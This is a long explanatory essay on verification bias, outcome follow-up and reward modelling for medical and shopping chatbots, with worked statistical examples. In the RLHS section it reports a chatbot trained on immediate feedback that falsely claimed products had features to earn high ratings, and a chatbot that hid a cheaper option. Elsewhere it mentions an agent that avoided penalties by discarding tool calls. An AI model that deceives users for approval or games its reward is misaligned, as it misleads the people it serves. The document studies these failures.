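Among the people whom doctors checked, the test caught 80 of 81 cancers, a sensitivity of 99%. But doctors checked only 450 of the 9,000 people with clear results, and they found one cancer. That rate suggests about 20 missed cancers among all 9,000, so the test caught 80 of about 100 cancers, a sensitivity of about 80%.

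Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. It takes the share of checked people who have the disease, separately for each test result, and applies it to everyone with that result:

corrected sensitivity = n₊d₊ / (n₊d₊ + n₋d₋)

n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who tested positive and negative, and d₊ and d₋ are the shares of those checked in each group who have the disease. The correction is a form of inverse probability weighting in which each checked negative counts as 20 people. It also raises the estimated specificity from 33% to 91%, because the uncorrected estimate includes all 920 false alarms but only 449 of the roughly 8,980 correct clear results.

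The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, the people doctors check are as likely to have the disease as the people they don't. Random selection guarantees this, apart from chance. But in ordinary care, doctors usually have a reason to investigate someone with a negative test, such as a lump. Suppose they had checked the 450 people with symptoms instead and found 10 of the 20 missed cancers. The formula would scale those 10 up to an estimated 200 missed cancers and put the sensitivity at 29%. A chatbot developer would make the same mistake by assuming that users who write back because they feel worse are typical of everyone the chatbot reassured.

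*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns of this bias when doctors use more than the test result to decide whom to check. Researchers can reduce it by applying the correction separately to groups of similar patients. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, for example, takes account of imaging and clinical findings. The data must be missing at random within each group, so the records must include every disease-related reason for checking a patient.

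### How one missed cancer changes the estimate

In the example, the corrected sensitivity depends on a single cancer found in the random check. If the check had found none, the estimate would be 100%, and if it had found two, 67%. Even if the test missed 20 cancers, there is a 36% chance that a random 450 people would include none of them. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 42% to 99%.

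Cronin and Vickers show that this is a general problem in screening, where false negatives are rare. They simulated 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had a disease, and checked about 10% of them, mostly those with high test results. The test's true score was 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five random rounds of checks on the same people gave corrected scores from 0.55 to 0.85. Over 2,000 rounds, the corrected score was about right on average, but a study of 5,000 people was only about as precise as a study of 100 people who were all checked.

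Which people get checked can matter more than how many. In one version of their simulation, Cronin and Vickers checked 60% of people overall but almost nobody with a low result. The corrected scores were less stable than when they checked only 10% and spread the checks more evenly.

The same weakness affects published results. A study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no false negatives. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single false negative would have lowered it to 70%. A study of heart scans had 32 false negatives and a corrected sensitivity of 65%. If it had found 25 or 40 instead, that figure would have changed by only three points.

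### How a missed cancer gets into the records

A screening programme can't perform biopsies on thousands of women with normal mammograms, so it waits to see which of them are later diagnosed with breast cancer. An *interval cancer* is a breast cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. England invites women from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday every three years. According to the national guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 more have an interval cancer.

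These cancers are recorded without the woman having to make a complaint. *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, also guidance for England, instructs the clinic that diagnoses a cancer to ask whether the woman has had screening in the past three years, and to contact the screening service and send it the new images. In New Zealand, officials have found interval cancers by matching screening records with the national cancer registry, as Te Whatu Ora's *Interval Cancers in BreastScreen Aotearoa 1999–2007* describes. Matching works even if the woman never mentions her earlier mammogram and her doctor never asks about it.

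An interval cancer may have grown since the screening or been invisible on the mammogram, so it does not prove that anyone made a mistake. In England, at least two reviewers therefore examine the old mammogram independently, before they see the images from the diagnosis. They find that about 80% of interval cancers were not visible, 13% had signs so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7% had signs that most readers would have caught. So only about one woman in 5,000 screened has an interval cancer that most readers should have found.

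That share depends on how strictly reviewers define a miss. Under the English guidance, they call a result unsatisfactory only if they all agree that the woman needed further tests. If they disagree, or the signs are obvious only in hindsight, they put the case in the middle category. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swiss review with a broader definition, in which radiologists classed 37 of 119 interval cancers (31%) as potentially missed because the earlier mammogram showed visible signs.

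Follow-up doesn't find every missed cancer. If one grows slowly, the next screening may find it first, and it will then count as a success for that screening. A missed cancer may also go unrecorded if the woman moves abroad or dies of something else. But the programme is still far more likely to observe a missed cancer than if it relied on women to report mistakes.

Once a clear result is known to have been wrong, developers can train on it. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes an example in Transpara, a commercial AI system for reading mammograms. The system's training and test data included earlier mammograms on which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer, with the suspicious area marked. In retrospective studies, Transpara put 45% of interval cancers in the highest of its ten risk levels,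 which contains only about a tenth of all examinations.

### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

Lång and colleagues then tested Transpara in a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, only examinations at the highest risk level had two readers, and the rest had one. The radiologists saw the risk score for every examination, and at the top three levels Transpara also marked suspicious areas.

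Removing the second reader from most examinations cut the number of readings by 44%, but it could also have led to more missed cancers. Early results could not rule this out. Among the first 80,000 women, screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group. A system could find more cancers in total by detecting many slow-growing ones while missing a few fast-growing ones, and the women would be worse off. Some of the extra cancers might also never have caused trouble. Doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis.

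The researchers had therefore made the interval cancer rate the trial's main outcome. Interval cancers are the ones that surfaced after a clear result, and they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women. The table adds the number of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and the detection rates from a review by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

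| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial's aim was to show that AI support would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers, and it narrowly achieved that. It therefore gives good evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without a large increase in missed cancers, but only weak evidence that AI support reduces missed cancers.

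The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if no interval cancer is prevented. With 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women and the standard group's interval cancer rate of 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would already be 78%.

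In total, doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the standard group. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar underlying rates of cancer. Unless the difference is due to chance, the extra cancers must be ones that will appear later in the standard group or would never have appeared at all. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

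A 12% reduction would be substantial if real. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If that also holds here, perfect reading would have prevented only about 19 to 28 of the standard group's 93 interval cancers. The AI group had 11 fewer than the standard group. But a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of that size.

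### Letting raters see how the advice turned out

Raters of chatbot answers could also wait to see the outcome before rating them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a quicker version, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome.

Their main task involves a shopping chatbot. For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The chatbot has a list of the televisions' features, but the customer has to ask about them. With immediate feedback, the rater judges the chatbot right after the conversation. With hindsight feedback, the customer first decides what to buy, and the rater learns whether the purchase meets the requirement. Two similar tasks involve choosing restaurants and online courses. For training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, raters and outcomes.

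Liang and colleagues measured how well the customer really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

Training with immediate feedback led Llama-2-7B to generate false claims that products had certain features. Its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true score was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but the true score was higher, at 0.18.

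The researchers also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, with about half using each version. Participants rated the chatbot after choosing whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
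| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so those ratings alone would not have identified the more honest one. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On tests of how often a model makes things up, the version trained with hindsight averaged 0.50, which was better than the 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback and the 0.44 for the original model.

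The participants were shopping for an assigned product and learned the outcome within minutes, but only buyers learned anything new. If a chatbot wrongly said that no product was suitable, the customer would leave without learning of the mistake, just as a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Liang and colleagues show a related failure. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two were suitable, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 one had adjustable racks. The customer bought it, and its racks were adjustable, so the outcome didn't reveal the cheaper option. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which raters see full information about every option. Those raters could catch this error, but real customers rarely have such information.

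### When the simulator makes the same mistake

Hindsight feedback works because it removes the benefit of persuading the rater. A rater who must predict how advice will turn out may rely on what the chatbot said, so a falsely optimistic answer earns a better rating. In RLHS, the outcome comes from a simulator that doesn't need to see the conversation, so telling the customer that a television has 8K resolution doesn't change the television's features in the simulation.

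The rater also has to see far enough ahead. Suppose each step into the future counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and the best and worst rewards at any step differ by R. Liang and colleagues show that if raters see N steps ahead, the later events they miss can change the comparison between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, this limit is about 1.1 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. The result assumes that the rater sees accurate outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a simulator that predicts them wrongly.

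Liang and colleagues also used the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, to simulate the outcomes. The true score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But in this task, a list of features determines whether a purchase was suitable. No such list exists for a patient, so a simulator has to predict the course of the illness from its training. Like a language model that labels unrated answers, it may make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

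In the earlier example, 1,000 users each have a 10% risk, and a missed emergency does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit. Suppose the chatbot and the simulator both put that risk at 0.5%.

| Advice to all 1,000 users | Harm in the simulation | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at home | 500 (5 missed emergencies) | 10,000 (100 missed emergencies) |
| See a doctor | 995 (995 unnecessary visits) | 900 (900 unnecessary visits) |

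A rater who trusts the simulation will prefer the advice to wait, even though it does far more harm. The rater might have hesitated without the simulation, but now has apparent evidence that waiting is safe. The chatbot also has an incentive to recommend actions whose simulated outcomes are too optimistic, because its advice influences what the user does next.

Even an accurate simulator can mislead if raters see only one outcome and just choose the better of two answers. In this example, 90% of users have no emergency, and the advice to wait is better for them because it saves a visit. That advice would win 90% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward model would score it 2.2 points higher. To avoid this, raters would have to see the full range of outcomes or record how much worse the bad ones were.

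A developer could follow up real patients to check whether a simulator is too optimistic. If 10% of a random sample of users with these symptoms had an emergency and the simulator predicted 0.5%, the developer would know not to train on its outcomes. This check needs far fewer patients than training on real outcomes would, but someone still has to find out what happened to them.

### What follow-up would require of a chatbot operator

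An operator would first need to link conversations to medical records. Sweden gives each resident a personal identity number, which makes it easier to find a later diagnosis, but a chatbot account may contain little more than an email address. OpenAI could possibly make the link for some users, since it announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* on 23 July 2026 that adults in the United States could connect Apple Health and supported medical records. These users are not a random sample, and their records may omit care at hospitals outside the supported systems. If they disconnect an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, possibly before a missed illness appears.

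In its July announcement, OpenAI also promises not to train its foundation models on connected records or conversations that draw on them, whatever training setting the user has chosen. Other conversations follow the user's setting. The earlier rule, in OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, was broader and covered every chat in the product's separate space for health questions.

Many health conversations can therefore still enter training. In the earlier version, more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside the separate space. OpenAI could learn from the user's reaction to an answer, but it can't use the connected medical record as a training label, so it can't use a later hospital admission to train the model that its reassurance was wrong.

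This does not necessarily prevent OpenAI from using outcomes to evaluate its models. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 29 June 2026, says that a limited number of authorised staff and service providers might access health data to improve model safety, unless the user has opted out. The notice does not say whether that includes checking what happened to users after they received an answer.

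HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protects data held by health providers and insurers but does not apply to consumer products such as ChatGPT Health. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios (*OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*, 2026) that each company sets its own rules for collecting and using such data. Some states have added protections, and OpenAI's notice cites laws in Washington and Nevada.

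An operator that wants to follow up its users should ask for consent before anyone knows the outcome. If it asks afterwards, people who became seriously ill may be unable to reply, or may be more eager to reply than others. The Swedish trial avoided most of this problem by including every woman who did not opt out, and an ethics authority waived written consent. A chatbot company would have trouble justifying the same approach, because its users did not come to it for a public health programme.

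The operator would also have to decide what to tell users when follow-up reveals a mistake. In England, if reviewers agree that a cancer was obvious on the earlier mammogram, the screening service must write to the woman and offer her the results of the review.

Follow-up also takes time. The first women joined the Swedish trial in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. New chatbot models can arrive sooner than that. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as its strongest model for health in July 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A missed stroke or severe asthma attack might be discovered within a few days, but a missed cancer could take months or years. The operator should choose the follow-up period for each kind of problem in advance. A period that is too short will miss slow illnesses, and one that is too long will include new illnesses that the chatbot could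 not have recognised.

Even then, a bad outcome doesn't show that the advice was bad. A user might ask about a harmless headache and have an unrelated stroke two weeks later. Reviewers could judge the original conversation without knowing what happened next, much as English radiologists examine the old mammogram before the new one. But the radiologists still know that the woman developed cancer, which can bias their judgment. A chatbot operator could reduce this bias by mixing in similar conversations that ended well.

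Reviewers can judge whether an answer was reasonable, but not how much harm it caused. To measure harm, the operator could run an A/B test that compares users' later health instead of their ratings. Unrelated illness would be about equally common in both groups. The comparison should include everyone who asked a health question, not only those who received reassurance. Otherwise a model that reassured only the healthiest users would look safer than it was.

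The operator would also need a suitable measure of harm, such as deaths, admissions to intensive care or the stage of a disease at diagnosis. Visits to an emergency department would be a poor measure, because a model that correctly sends more people there would appear to do more harm.

Such outcomes are rare, so the groups would have to be large. If serious harm affected 1.2 in 1,000 users with one model and 1.0 in 1,000 with the other, the operator would need about 430,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many women for a screening trial would be very difficult, but OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. The main obstacle would be getting permission to link enough users to their medical records.

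## Copied answers as rewards: correcting for reactions users never give

Most chatbot operators can record what users do with an answer. Someone who copies an answer into a document probably liked it, and unlike rating, copying serves the user's own purposes. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* presents ImplicitRM, a method for training a reward model on copies and similar reactions. The main difficulty is deciding how to treat answers that nobody copied.

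### What an uncopied answer means

Users may decide not to copy an answer because it was bad, or because it was good and they only needed to read it. The data contain no corrective feedback, since no action marks an answer as wrong. If a user recognizes that a reassuring answer is false and closes the window, the record looks the same as if the user had read a good answer and left satisfied.

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data like these, where some positive cases are labeled and nothing else is. Medical records are a typical example. They list diagnosed diseases, but a patient without a diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes.

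Users also copy some kinds of answer more readily than others. Suppose they like 80% of answers both to factual questions and in open conversation. They copy half of the factual answers they like, to use in their own work, but only 5% of the conversational answers they like. A reward model that counts every uncopied answer as bad would estimate that 40% of factual answers and 4% of conversational answers are good.

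Differences in how often people copy answers to different types of request do limited damage if training only compares answers to the same prompt. But copying rates can also differ between those answers. A user who reads "go to the emergency department now" needs to act and has little reason to copy the sentence, while a user who reads a calm explanation of why the symptom is harmless might forward it to a worried relative. The correct warning could then earn fewer copies than the false reassurance even if users liked both equally.

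### Correcting for a known reaction rate

The reaction rate is the share of liked answers that users copy. If it is the same for all answers, dividing the copy rate by the reaction rate gives the share of answers that users liked. For example, if users copy 20% of answers and the reaction rate is 25%, they liked 80% of the answers. Bekker and Davis point out that when the reaction rate is constant, even a model that treats uncopied answers as bad would rank the answers correctly.

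When the reaction rate varies but the developer knows it, a modified form of weighting still works. Ordinary inverse probability weighting does not, because nobody copies a disliked answer, so there are no recorded dislikes to weight. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) instead estimates the dislikes by subtraction. Suppose users copied 20 of 100 answers at a reaction rate of 25%. Each copy then represents four liked answers, three of them uncopied. The method first counts all 80 uncopied answers as disliked, then subtracts three for each copy. This gives 20 × 4 = 80 liked answers and 80 − 60 = 20 disliked ones.

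### How ImplicitRM works

Developers rarely know the reaction rate, so ImplicitRM tries to learn it from the same records as the users' preferences. It starts from the equation

Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the user copied the answer and 0 otherwise. Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer, and T is 1 if the user was willing to react. Users copy an answer only if they like it and are willing to react, so answers fall into four groups, and the three groups without a copy look identical in the log. The percentages below assume that users like 80% of answers and are willing to react to 25%.

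| Group | Liked | Willing to react | Copied | Share of all answers | Share of uncopied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% | – |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 60% | 75% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 5% | 6.25% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 15% | 18.75% |

The method trains two models together. One is the reward model, which estimates the chance that the user liked an answer, and the other estimates the chance that the user was willing to react. Each round of training has three steps:

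1. The two estimates give the probability that an uncopied answer belongs to each of the three hidden groups, as in the last column.
2. The reward model trains on every copied answer as liked. It trains on an uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked, here 75% and 25%.
3. The other model trains in the same way on willingness to react, which is certain for a copied answer and has a probability of 6.25% for an uncopied one.

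The paper proves that this training is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that the reward model's average loss equals the loss it would have if the developer knew what every user thought. To get the 75% right, however, the developer would already need to know the 80% and the 25%. The theorem therefore justifies the formula for combining the estimates, but doesn't show that training will produce correct estimates.

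### Results with simulated reactions

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public data sets. None of them records whether users copied an answer, so the researchers turned existing scores into likes and dislikes and simulated the reactions. The scores were helpfulness in HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall score in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared each reward model's predictions with the true labels in a separate test set. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

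| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count uncopied answers as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| SDR, a doubly robust method | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| NNPU, for positive and unlabeled data | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| LaGAM, for positive and unlabeled data | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| SelectMix, for noisy labels | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
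| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, ahead of the next-best method by 0.03 to 0.05, but it had the lowest mean absolute error only on PKU-SafeRLHF. The correction helped most when reactions were scarce. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over a method that counts uncopied answers as bad was about 0.65 when users reacted to 10% of the answers they liked, and 0.10 when they reacted to 90%.

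The simulation favored the method. According to the paper's appendix, a liked answer always triggered a reaction, and a disliked one did so half the time. The researchers then hid reactions at random until a chosen share of liked answers had one. Reactions to disliked answers are never observed because they don't lead to a copy. If the description is complete, all liked answers had the same reaction rate, so the experiments did not test the difference between factual questions and conversation that motivated the method.

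Freezing the model of reaction rates gave worse results, which the researchers took as evidence that the rates varied. But an inaccurate frozen rate could also worsen results, even if the true rates didn't vary.

The researchers also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two small language models, and an AI judge scored how safely the two handled harmful requests. On one test, WildGuardMix, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.88 after training with ImplicitRM and 0.77 with the simplest method. The simulated users behind this result disliked an answer when annotators had rated it as more harmful, which real users can't be relied on to do.

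### Two explanations for the same copies

Even with unlimited data, we can't separate preference from willingness to react using copies alone. If users copy 20% of answers of a certain kind, they might like 80% of all answers of that kind and copy 25% of the ones they like, or like 40% and copy 50%. ImplicitRM could fit the data equally well with either pair of rates.

| | Mostly good answers, few reactions | Mostly bad answers, more reactions |
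|---|---|---|
| Users like | 80% | 40% |
| Reaction rate | 25% | 50% |
| Copy rate | 20% | 20% |
| Uncopied answers that ImplicitRM counts as liked | 75% | 25% |
| Estimated share liked after another round | 80% | 40% |

In the first column, the 20% of answers that users copied all count as liked, as does 75% of the remaining 80%. The total is 80%, the same as the starting estimate. The second column likewise returns to 40%. If the estimated share of liked answers and the estimated chance that a user copies a liked answer both start at 50%, repeated training moves both to about 45%, which also fits the 20% copy rate. For answers of a single kind, the result therefore depends on the starting point.

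Having many kinds of answer helps separate the two chances only if the developer restricts how they can vary. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, call this separation "clearly impossible in general". They prove that it becomes possible if both chances follow the logistic formula, but even then the data don't show which formula describes preference and which describes willingness to react. To decide, they assume that one formula has larger coefficients than the other. ImplicitRM has the same problem. Its two models have the same design and take the same input, and exchanging their roles would leave the fit to the copies unchanged.

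Bekker and colleagues suggest assuming that the reaction rate depends on fewer characteristics than preference does. If it depends only on the type of request, for example, the copy rate correctly ranks the answers within each type. To turn ranks into percentages, a developer can also assume that everyone likes the best answers of each type. If users copy those 25% of the time, the reaction rate is 25%, and an answer with a 20% copy rate has an 80% chance of being liked. If users copy the best answers 50% of the time, the second explanation is right. The ImplicitRM simulation comes close to meeting both assumptions because it uses a single reaction rate and one fixed label per answer, which may help explain its good results. Neither assumption is safe when people copy reassurances more readily than warnings.

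Search engines have a similar problem, because people click on a result only if they notice it and find it relevant. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) works out when click records can separate noticing from relevance. The paper represents each position on the page as a dot, and joins two dots with a line if the same kind of result has appeared in both positions. Click records determine relevance, up to a common scale, exactly when every dot can be reached from every other along the lines. If some can't be reached, the search company can move some results to new positions, or assume that two positions get equal attention.

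A chatbot company could borrow the first remedy by showing the same answers with a large copy button to some users and a small one to others. If users copied 20% of answers with the large button and 10% with the small one, the company could infer that the large button doubles the reaction rate, but not whether the reaction rates are 25% and 12.5% or 50% and 25%. The company couldn't run the same test on an answer's content, such as by turning a warning into a reassurance, because that would also change what the user is judging.

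ImplicitRM also assumes that, for a given answer, liking it and being willing to react are unrelated. *A General Framework for Pairwise Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) avoids this assumption for personal search, where the system puts results that suit the user in more visible places. With a chatbot, the user's knowledge could affect both. Suppose half the readers of an answer know medicine, and 20% of them like the answer while 80% are willing to react. The other readers all like it, but 10% are willing to react. Overall, 60% like the answer, the average willingness is 45%, and 13% copy it. Dividing 13% by 45% would give an estimate that 29% like it.

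### Liking an answer does not make it right

Suppose a developer solves all these problems and learns exactly what every user thought of 1,000 reassurances, 100 of which are false. Users can't tell which are false, so they like 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, and copy a fifth of those they like.

| | True reassurances | False reassurances |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 900 | 100 |
| Copied | 162 | 18 |
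| Liked, after a perfect correction | 810 (90%) | 90 (90%) |

The correction recovers the 72 users who liked a false reassurance without copying it, and the reward model now counts them as further evidence that such answers are good. If users found false reassurances slightly more comforting than true ones, the reward model would score the false ones higher. Like the thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o's training, the corrected data doesn't record whether the answer was right.

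Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on ImplicitRM, allow for mistaken approval in *CleanRM*. Their model has two error rates, μ for the chance that a good answer gets a bad label and ν for the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. Both can differ from answer to answer. They note that noisy feedback alone generally can't determine these rates, so they add a small set of labels that they treat as correct, which could come from experts. In their experiments, which again used simulated noise, this set was 5% of the training data. R² rose to between 0.34 and 0.80 on the same three data sets, compared with 0.29 to 0.77 for the best rival method.

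Their correction turns an approval rate into the chance that an answer is good:

(approval rate − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If users approve 90% of true reassurances and 60% of false ones, μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.6. An approval rate of 75% then means a 50% chance that the reassurance is true. But if users can't recognise false reassurances and approve 90% of both kinds, μ + ν is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Pan and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. When it occurs, the developer can learn only from the expert labels.

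### Evaluating a new model with old logs

If the developer has reliable verdicts, but only on an old model's answers, counterfactual evaluation can use those records to estimate how well a new model would have done, without trying it on users.

Suppose the old model answered 1,000 similar questions about a symptom. It reassured the user 800 times and recommended a doctor's visit 200 times. Doctors later approved 60% of the reassurances and 90% of the recommendations, or 66% of all the answers. The new model would reassure 20% of users and recommend a doctor's visit to 80%.

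Each record gets an *importance weight*, which is the new model's probability of giving that answer divided by the old model's. A reassurance has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a recommendation has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The 480 approved reassurances therefore count as 120, and the 180 approved recommendations count as 720. The new model's estimated approval rate is 840 in 1,000, or 84%.

The alternative is the *direct method*, which trains a model to predict the verdict on any answer and averages its predictions for the new model. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, explain that this method tends to suffer from bias, because the predictions may be wrong, while weighting tends to suffer from large random errors. The doubly robust estimator combines them. It starts with the predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

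estimate = average of [prediction for the new model + weight × (actual verdict − predicted verdict)]

Suppose the prediction model wrongly predicts that doctors will approve 70% of each kind of answer. The direct estimate for the new model is then 70%. Doctors actually approved reassurances at a rate 10 points lower than predicted, which contributes 800 × 0.25 × (−0.1) = −20 approvals to the correction. They approved recommendations at a rate 20 points higher than predicted, which contributes 200 × 4 × 0.2 = 160. These add up to 140 approvals per 1,000 answers, or 14 points, so the final estimate is 84%.

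The estimator is also right when the predictions are accurate but the weights are wrong, because the prediction errors then average zero, leaving nothing to correct. In the table, the wrong weights come from assuming that the old model recommended a doctor 40% of the time.

| Predictions | Weights | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 70% | 84% | 84% |
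| Right | Wrong | 84% | 52% | 84% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 70% | 52% | 75% |

A chatbot developer can record the old model's probabilities exactly, so wrong weights should be easy to avoid. But the weights can be very large, because real answers are long and the weight for an answer multiplies the ratios for all its words. If the new model gives every word of a 100-word answer a probability 10% higher than the old model did, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. A few such records can dominate the estimate.

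*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared these methods on about 5,000 prompts, with answers from five configurations of language models. Weighting failed badly, even after the researchers evened out the weights. The doubly robust estimator did no better than the direct method when the models' answers overlapped little, although the researchers had expected doubly robust methods to do best. *OTROPE* (2026) found that weighting and doubly robust estimation also performed poorly in a simulation with weak overlap, though the simulation used simple probability distributions instead of text.

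### When the old model never gave the answer

Weighting also assumes that the old model had some chance of giving every answer the new model might give. If it never gave some of those answers, the logs have *deficient support*, a failure of overlap. Suppose the new model reassures 20% of users, sends 50% to a doctor and tells 30% to call an ambulance. The old model never told anyone to call an ambulance. If the new model's true approval rate is 84% and doctors would approve 90% of its ambulance answers, those answers contribute 27 percentage points. The weighted estimate leaves them out, so it is 57%.

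*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives a simple test for the problem. With enough records, the average weight and the share of the new model's answers that the old model could never have given add up to 1. Here the average weight is 0.7, so the logs contain no information about 30% of the new model's answers.

Leaving out an answer gives it a reward of 0, so the direction of the error depends on the reward scale. If approval scores 1 and rejection 0, an unseen answer is treated as a certain failure. If the developer records only complaints, scoring them −1 and everything else 0, an unseen answer counts as perfect. On this second scale, the estimate in the ambulance example is −0.13. It would stay the same even if doctors rejected every ambulance answer, which would make the true value −0.43. Cursor's agent avoided penalties in the same way when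 its discarded tool calls scored 0 and its ordinary failures scored below 0.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies on an image-classification data set and a credit-card data set, with simulated logs:

- Forbidding answers that the old model never gave worked poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best option. A chatbot that had never recommended an ambulance could not start to do so.
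- Filling in the missing rewards worked well when the prediction model was good. The doubly robust estimator does this automatically, since it has no record with which to correct the prediction for an unseen answer. When the researchers made the prediction model worse by withholding some of its inputs, this approach deteriorated.
- Limiting how often the new model may give unseen answers worked well on both data sets and didn't depend on a prediction model.

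These remedies limit the damage but don't measure how good the unseen answers are. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes trying those answers on users only where the logs have no information. A chatbot developer can also generate the missing answers with the new model and have doctors judge them before any user sees them.

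### When nobody recorded the outcome

The old model may have given an answer thousands of times without anyone recording whether it was right. Importance weights don't help because they correct for how often a model gives an answer, not for how often the outcome is recorded.

This example uses the old model's 800 reassurances and 200 recommendations again, but the verdicts now come from users instead of doctors. Half the users who received the 480 correct reassurances report that all went well, while only a tenth of those who received the 320 false ones report the error. The log then contains 240 successes and 32 failures for reassurances, so they appear to be right 88% of the time instead of 60%. We also assume that the log is complete for recommendations, which are right 90% of the time.

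| | True success rate | Success rate according to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (80% reassurances) | 66% | 88.6% |
| New model (20% reassurances) | 84% | 89.6% |

An 18-point improvement now appears to be only one point, and the developer might reasonably decide that the new model isn't worth releasing. The test by Sachdeva and colleagues would not detect the error, because the old model gave both kinds of answer often and the average weight across all 1,000 answers is therefore exactly 1. A doubly robust estimator would also fail if its prediction model was trained on the same log, since it would predict 88% for reassurances and the recorded outcomes would match.

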